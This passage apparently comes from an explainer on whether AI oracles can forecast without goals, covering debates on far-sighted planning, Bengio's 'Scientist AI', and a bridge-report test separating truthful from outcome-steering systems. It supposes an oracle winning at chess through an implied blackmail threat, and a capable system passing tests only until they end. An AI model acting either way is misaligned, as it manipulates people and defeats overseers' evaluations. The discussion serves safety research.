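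The other commenter asked Byrnes to write such a preference down exactly, because it might be so complicated that training would be unlikely to produce it. Byrnes acknowledged that he had not. An exact version would have to specify, for example, whether a user who always follows the AI's very persuasive advice still has power. Byrnes's example therefore makes it plausible that far-sighted planning can coexist with safer goals, but it gives developers no method for instilling them.

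### Answering questions without acting

Other researchers would rather build a system that forecasts but has no goals about the world. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one called "Scientist AI". One part would produce theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to judge whether another AI's proposed action was too dangerous to allow.

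A commenter on Soares's post had already suggested that an oracle could, without wanting anything, design a fusion power plant and explain how to obtain the materials and manage the project. An oracle can't alter its training data to suit its aims, so the commenter saw no reason for training to produce aims. Someone replied that a design for a working plant has to allow for obstacles, so the oracle might do much the same thinking as an agent, only in a simulation. The reply also criticised Soares's definition of wanting, because under it, whether a system wants something depends on how the system is connected to the world as well as how it thinks.

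Critics of oracles sometimes claim that an oracle is as much an agent as any other system once people act on its answers. A defender of oracles proposed distinguishing oracles from agents by whether the system chooses its outputs so that a certain outcome occurs *whatever people do in response*.

For example, suppose a bridge is open, and a traffic service can report it as either open or closed. Trusting drivers cross if they read "open", and contrary drivers do the opposite.

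| How the service chooses its report | Trusting drivers | Contrary drivers |
|---|---|---|
| By whether it is true | Reports "open"; they cross | Reports "open"; they stay away |
| By whether drivers will cross | Reports "open"; they cross | Reports "closed"; they cross |

The two services behave identically as long as drivers trust them. If drivers respond differently, the truthful service still gives the same report and the outcome changes, while the steering service changes its report to keep the outcome the same. This is an instance of the argument's first premise, with people's response as the hidden circumstance. By this test, an oracle does not become an agent just because people use its answers.

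The test is less clear when an answer affects its own truth. If depositors will withdraw their money when an oracle predicts that their bank will fail, and leave it there otherwise, then predicting failure and predicting survival may both be self-fulfilling. Something other than truth must then determine which prediction the oracle should give. The defender of oracles set such cases aside.

Requests for plans cause a more practical difficulty, since a good plan must account for how people will respond. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagined asking an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a chess grandmaster. The oracle tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the oracle knows about his affair and will reveal it if he wins, so he tries to lose. The oracle was only answering a question that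 asked for whatever would secure a win. A critic raised the same worry about someone who asks an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installs it.

Christiano's question about X and Y helps distinguish these cases from an oracle with its own goals. If the player instead asks how to have an enjoyable game and gets honest advice, the pressure to win came from the original request. If the advice still favours winning, the oracle is pursuing something the player didn't ask for. Neither test is conclusive for a very capable system, which might recognise the test and give the expected answers until it ended.
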